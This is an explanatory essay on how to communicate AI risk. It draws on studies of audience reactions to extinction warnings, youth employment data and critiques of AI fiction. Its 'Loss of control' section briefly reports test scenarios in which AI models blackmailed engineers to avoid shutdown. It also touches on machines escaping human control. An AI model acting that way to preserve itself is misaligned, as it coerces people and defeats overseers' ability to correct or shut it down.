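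A live event also changed people's views, but it is harder to say by how much. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. His 13-minute talk was followed by a longer conversation, in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and by questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that the same 89 people gave before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

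The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. People chose from seven ranges, so the median's rise from 50% to 70% was a move of one range. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. The change was largest among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

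The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed after an hour with a sceptical speaker, or after answering the same question twice. The audience had chosen to attend, and started out far more worried than the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, whose median estimate was 5%. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. He and Kestin acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the talk, even in an anonymous poll. The result is good evidence only that newcomers in a receptive audience will report a higher risk straight after such an event.

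### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about AI's existential risks draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

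The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the difference just missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In the third and largest experiment, which repeated the question, people who had read them rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

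So a reader who learns about one danger does not seem to forget the other. But the critics are often talking about institutions, and the experiments measured individuals. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate both dangers as serious, while newspapers have limited space and research funders have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of humanlike AI, makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. Hoes was more careful than the article's title, saying in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

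### From worry to action

A message can raise concern without leading anyone to act. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. To explain this, the researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but they come from research on other subjects, and a ranking of messages can't show which is right. The researchers openly want to mobilise the public in favour of regulation, so others with less stake in the result should repeat the study.

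*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested economic messages in a much larger experiment, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants received either a short statement about automation and AI by an invented politician or no statement. One version promised higher productivity and new jobs, which is close to the hope for ease. Another warned of worse conditions and fewer jobs, which is close to the fear of obsolescence. A third combined the two.

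Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement had its largest effect on people's reasons, raising the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points. This increase came mostly from people who were initially optimistic rather than from those already worried.

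None of the statements significantly increased willingness to sign a petition. In the group that read nothing, 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The optimistic statement reduced this by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, which warned about jobs, increased support for government action but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation is therefore too broad. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition.

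### How long does it last?

Hou, Hoes and Kestin and their respective co-authors all measured opinions in the same sitting as the message. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later. By then, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred.

This is the best evidence on persistence among these experiments, and it suggests that a single message soon wears off. The effect may not have vanished completely, because with fewer than 3,000 people divided among four groups, a remaining difference of two or three points could easily go unnoticed. The American presidential election and the collapse of the German government had also given people much else to think about. The statements were mostly political rhetoric, and a message with unfamiliar facts might last longer. Battiston and colleagues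 cite earlier research in which new information had a longer effect than a reminder of something people already half believed.

Public opinion has shifted for longer than two months at a time. In December 2022, 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). By August 2023 it was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. During those eight months, ChatGPT spread rapidly and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so the poll can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of the product.

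Although the total stayed steady between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's age breakdown. A warning that affected everyone in the same way could not explain both changes.

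## How can the framework help a writer describe AI risk without hype or dismissal?

Cave and Dihal classified hopes and fears about AI but did not say how to write about them. The closest advice is in the 2018 report they helped to produce, in which the Royal Society suggested how scientists, journalists and officials might talk about AI.

### The Royal Society's advice

The team advised communicators to convey how certain each claim is, to offer several credible scenarios, and to bring in a wider range of people. It also thought that trying to control public narratives was "neither achievable nor desirable".

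Its warning about hype came from nuclear power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the American official in charge of atomic energy, promised electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear technology advanced more slowly than people who believed such promises expected, and this affected investment and policy. Decades later, people still cited his promise as an example of an inflated claim. The case shows how long a bad promise can embarrass a field, but not how much damage the promise did, because accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima also hurt nuclear power's reputation.

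Some workshop participants credited fear with improving nuclear safety. That fear came partly from pictures of mushroom clouds, which are a poor guide to what can go wrong in a power station. An inaccurate fear can evidently have a useful result, but that doesn't justify spreading one, because nobody can tell in advance whether it will make engineers more careful or put the public off a useful technology.

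The report's cases of genetically modified crops and climate change are also useful to a writer. Arguments about the safety of the crops became mixed up with arguments about who owned them and who would profit. In the climate debate, words such as "unlikely" and "low confidence" meant different things to different groups, so a writer who only adds "uncertain" to a claim hasn't told readers much.

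The advice on scenarios has a weakness, which is that experts may underestimate how fast AI will advance. The Royal Society team wanted "key stakeholders" to agree on scenarios, but its own report put human-like AI decades or centuries away, "if it is ever possible at all". Much of the AI that seemed distant then has since arrived, so scenarios that the same experts agreed on in 2018 would probably have left out the AI of 2026. A writer should therefore include at least one scenario in which AI advances faster than most experts currently think likely. The Society has since archived the project's web page, *AI narratives*, with a warning that it may not reflect its current position.

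### Five steps for a writer

The following procedure is this reference's own. It applies Cave and Dihal's framework to a task they did not design it for.

1. Identify the pair of hope and fear that the audience is likely to hear.
2. Name the ability of the machine that lies behind both.
3. Say who controls that ability and how their control could fail.
4. Give the evidence and say how strong it is.
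5. Say who can do something about the risk.

The framework's claim of instability is that the same conditions make both the hope and the fear possible, so a writer can describe both by naming the ability behind them. This also gives readers something they can check in place of the vague word "AI". The question about control should cover everyone the machine affects, because it can harm people who never had any control over it, even while its owner has plenty.

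The framework classifies what people imagine about AI, so a writer needs other evidence to find out whether any of it is happening. A writer can also say who is able to act on a risk. Most people in the British survey felt unable to influence AI, and a warning that leaves this out may confirm that feeling.

### A worked example: young people's jobs

Most readers will interpret a story about AI and work as being about ease or obsolescence. In France, 62% of people think AI puts jobs at risk, according to the French Treasury's report *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026).

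Both the hope of ease and the fear of obsolescence come from AI's ability to automate tasks that people do for a living. According to DG Trésor, AI can replace workers, or it can make them more productive and so increase the demand for labour. Employers have most of the control, since they decide whether to use AI in place of junior staff or alongside them, so a worker can lose out even when that control doesn't fail.

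The most detailed evidence comes from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and divides occupations into five groups by how exposed the work is to language models. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three.

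From this they calculate that young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). The 19% compares two groups, and the number of jobs fell by much less. Experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks.

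The case for blaming AI is reasonable but incomplete. The employment gap for young workers remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms, and when they allow for remote work and rising interest rates. It also widened from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. But the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is larger in this sample than in national surveys. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT. The researchers call their findings descriptive, and in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they don't know whether the patterns will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. Miners took canaries underground to warn of a danger that would soon reach everyone, so the canary metaphor in the title of the paper itself implies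 a forecast that the researchers declined to make.

The French evidence on hiring is similar. Since the end of 2022, employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. A firm can hire fewer people without shrinking if fewer leave, but the drop in hiring can still make it harder for young people to find a first job.

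Canadian researchers have found less evidence of an effect. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a study for Statistics Canada, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Growth was weaker among people under 30 (Academica, *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*). Statistics Canada has also found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations, with no matching rise in the rate at which workers lose or leave jobs. It measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, so generative AI can't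 explain all of it.

### Three versions of one passage

The French findings appeared on 8 October. The next day Rahmoune (2026), in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes*, wrote that AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent contracts a year in France. Delacroix (2026), in *L'IA vole 75 000 emplois par an aux jeunes diplômés*, wrote that AI was stealing 75,000 jobs a year from young graduates. Both "destroyed" and "stealing" misdescribe an employer's decision not to hire someone.

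A short headline can avoid this. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* described the same figure as 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for the young, and specified that this meant people aged 21 to 29 in the most exposed occupations. But even this headline began with "Generative AI" and a colon, so readers had to infer the cause.

A hyped passage on the subject might go like this:

> AI is wiping out a generation's careers. It has already destroyed 75,000 permanent jobs a year in France and a fifth of young Americans' jobs in exposed occupations. Older workers are next.

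The passage gets the American figure wrong by treating the 19% gap as a loss. It also assumes that AI caused everything the researchers observed, ends with an unsupported forecast, and gives readers nothing to do except worry.

A dismissive passage can use true facts as well:

> People have worried about robots taking their jobs since the first robot stories, and there is still plenty of work. Employment is growing, Statistics Canada has cleared AI of blame, and young people are struggling for the usual economic reasons.

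American records show that growth in total employment can hide a fall among the young. Finding little evidence of an effect does not prove that there is none. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of "the usual economic reasons" and found that they did not explain the gap. The age of a fear also has no bearing on whether it is coming true now.

A plain version takes more space:

> Language models can now do some of the routine work that employers used to give to beginners. In a large sample of American payrolls, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. French employers have also cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations, but Statistics Canada has found little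 evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada. Researchers do not yet know how much of the American gap AI has caused. Employers choose whether to use AI to replace junior staff or to help them, and governments could pay firms to keep training beginners.

The final sentence is the weakest part. In the American data, employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to assist their work, which suggests that employers' choices matter. But those occupations may differ in other ways, and none of these studies tested a training subsidy. A careful writer would use "could", as here, to present the subsidy as an option without promising that it works.

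### Loss of control

A warning that AI might escape human control will remind many readers of an uprising, which implies a motive. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a London think-tank, the Sapience Project, found that nearly all careful accounts of the danger involve an indifferent machine rather than a hostile one. The machine harms people while pursuing some other goal. A writer can therefore describe the risk as coming from a machine's ability to act towards a goal without a person approving each step, not from hatred or a wish to rule.

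The blackmail tests, which provide some evidence on this, could be described as follows:

> In invented test scenarios, AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which makes one of the models, later found a training method that eliminated this kind of misconduct in its tests. The tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. Companies decide which actions their models may take without approval, and regulators can ask to see the test results.

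Real models did this, but in invented scenarios, and readers can understand both facts without knowing how the models did it. A headline such as "AI turns on its makers" would leave out that the scenarios were invented, and calling the result a rerun of HAL would leave out that the models were real.

### Is AI risk fiction that people have taken literally?

Some critics object to using stories about AI as a guide to the technology. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, complains that Cave and Dihal combine fiction with non-fiction without acknowledging how they differ, and that their broad categories leave out the history behind each work. The play *R.U.R.* supports the second complaint. It is a standard example of an uprising, but it is at least as much about obsolescence, since Heffernan points out that the factory's owners build robots as the cheapest possible labour and grow rich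 while workers lose their jobs.

Heffernan also argues that warnings about superintelligent machines come from novels. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and he referred to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). The people in that satire are so afraid of evolving machines that they destroy 271 years' worth of inventions. Butler said he was illustrating the misuse of an analogy. In Heffernan's view, Turing took the satire seriously and later researchers inherited his mistake.

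The history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. Turing gave his own reasons, such as that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Someone who disagrees has to answer those reasons rather than make fun of the mangle. Heffernan's explanation has the same problem. She suggests that people in the AI industry fear rogue machines as an unconscious way to avoid responsibility for the industry's environmental damage. This may be true of some of them, but their motives can't show what a machine will do.

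Heffernan is right, though, that a story alone is not evidence, and neither are 300 of them. Cave and Dihal's classification can help a writer anticipate what readers will think of, but it doesn't show how likely any of those things are.

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021) that machines in films have whatever abilities the drama requires. Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, has a human face because the plot depends on a man falling in love with her. Such machines are also metaphors. Skynet can stand for a dictatorship that nobody can resist, and in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Hermann interpreted Ava as representing intelligent women whom men see as a threat.

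Cave and Dihal wrote that narratives about intelligent machines should broadly reflect the actual state of the technology. Hermann accepts this for science communication but not for fiction, which seems right. Her best example is *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), a documentary about whether machines could be conscious. The example is awkward for Cave and Dihal because their own centre helped to make the film. In some scenes, a child actor plays an AI trying to escape from a research facility. Hermann asks what a factual film gains from this. The scenes probably attract viewers' attention while also suggesting that an AI is a sort of captive child.

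Hermann is less convincing about what the real risks are. In 2021 she wrote that they come from governments and companies that use software to score, manipulate and watch people, not from machines that act for themselves. That is a claim about technology, which interpreting films can't establish or refute. The blackmail tests have since given some reason to worry about both kinds of risk. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, was more cautious and left open whether extinction warnings are anything more than marketing and distraction.

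People who reject the warnings can also confuse fiction with argument. Eden found that critics often attacked the plot of a film instead of the actual hypothesis, and sometimes attributed that plot to researchers who had carefully rejected it. Eden wanted policymakers to treat the debate as legitimate, so he had a reason to notice his opponents' worst arguments. But the mistake he describes is easy to recognise, and critics who make it dismiss the hypothesis without addressing it.

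### Where the procedure can mislead

The framework pairs each hope with one fear, so a writer who follows it may feel obliged to give them equal space. This creates false balance when the evidence for them is unequal. Researchers already use AI to look for new drugs, but nobody has moved a human mind into a computer. An article on AI and medicine that devoted half its length to losing one's identity would make a remote possibility seem like a known risk of medical AI.

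A writer can also create a false balance between studies. The American and Canadian findings on jobs, for example, come from different data and different labour markets, so both may be right, and presenting them as cancelling out would be a mistake. This matters because the Royal Society's workshops on earlier technologies concluded that public confidence in a science depends partly on how much agreement communicators convey. The space each side gets should depend on the evidence for it, and a writer can explain in a sentence why one side gets less.

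The procedure can also lead a writer to put a risk in a pair where it doesn't belong. Recruitment software that favours men involves work, so a writer might file it under obsolescence and then look for figures on lost jobs, when the problem is discrimination in hiring. Similarly, a writer who files surveillance under uprising would look for a machine that disobeys, when the danger is that the wrong people control it.

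The environmental damage that most concerns Heffernan doesn't fit any of the four pairs of hopes and fears. A writer who asks which pair the audience will hear should therefore be able to answer "none" and still follow the other four steps. For a new data centre, for example, the writer can report how much electricity and water it will use, how reliable the estimates are, who decides where to build it and which authority could refuse permission.
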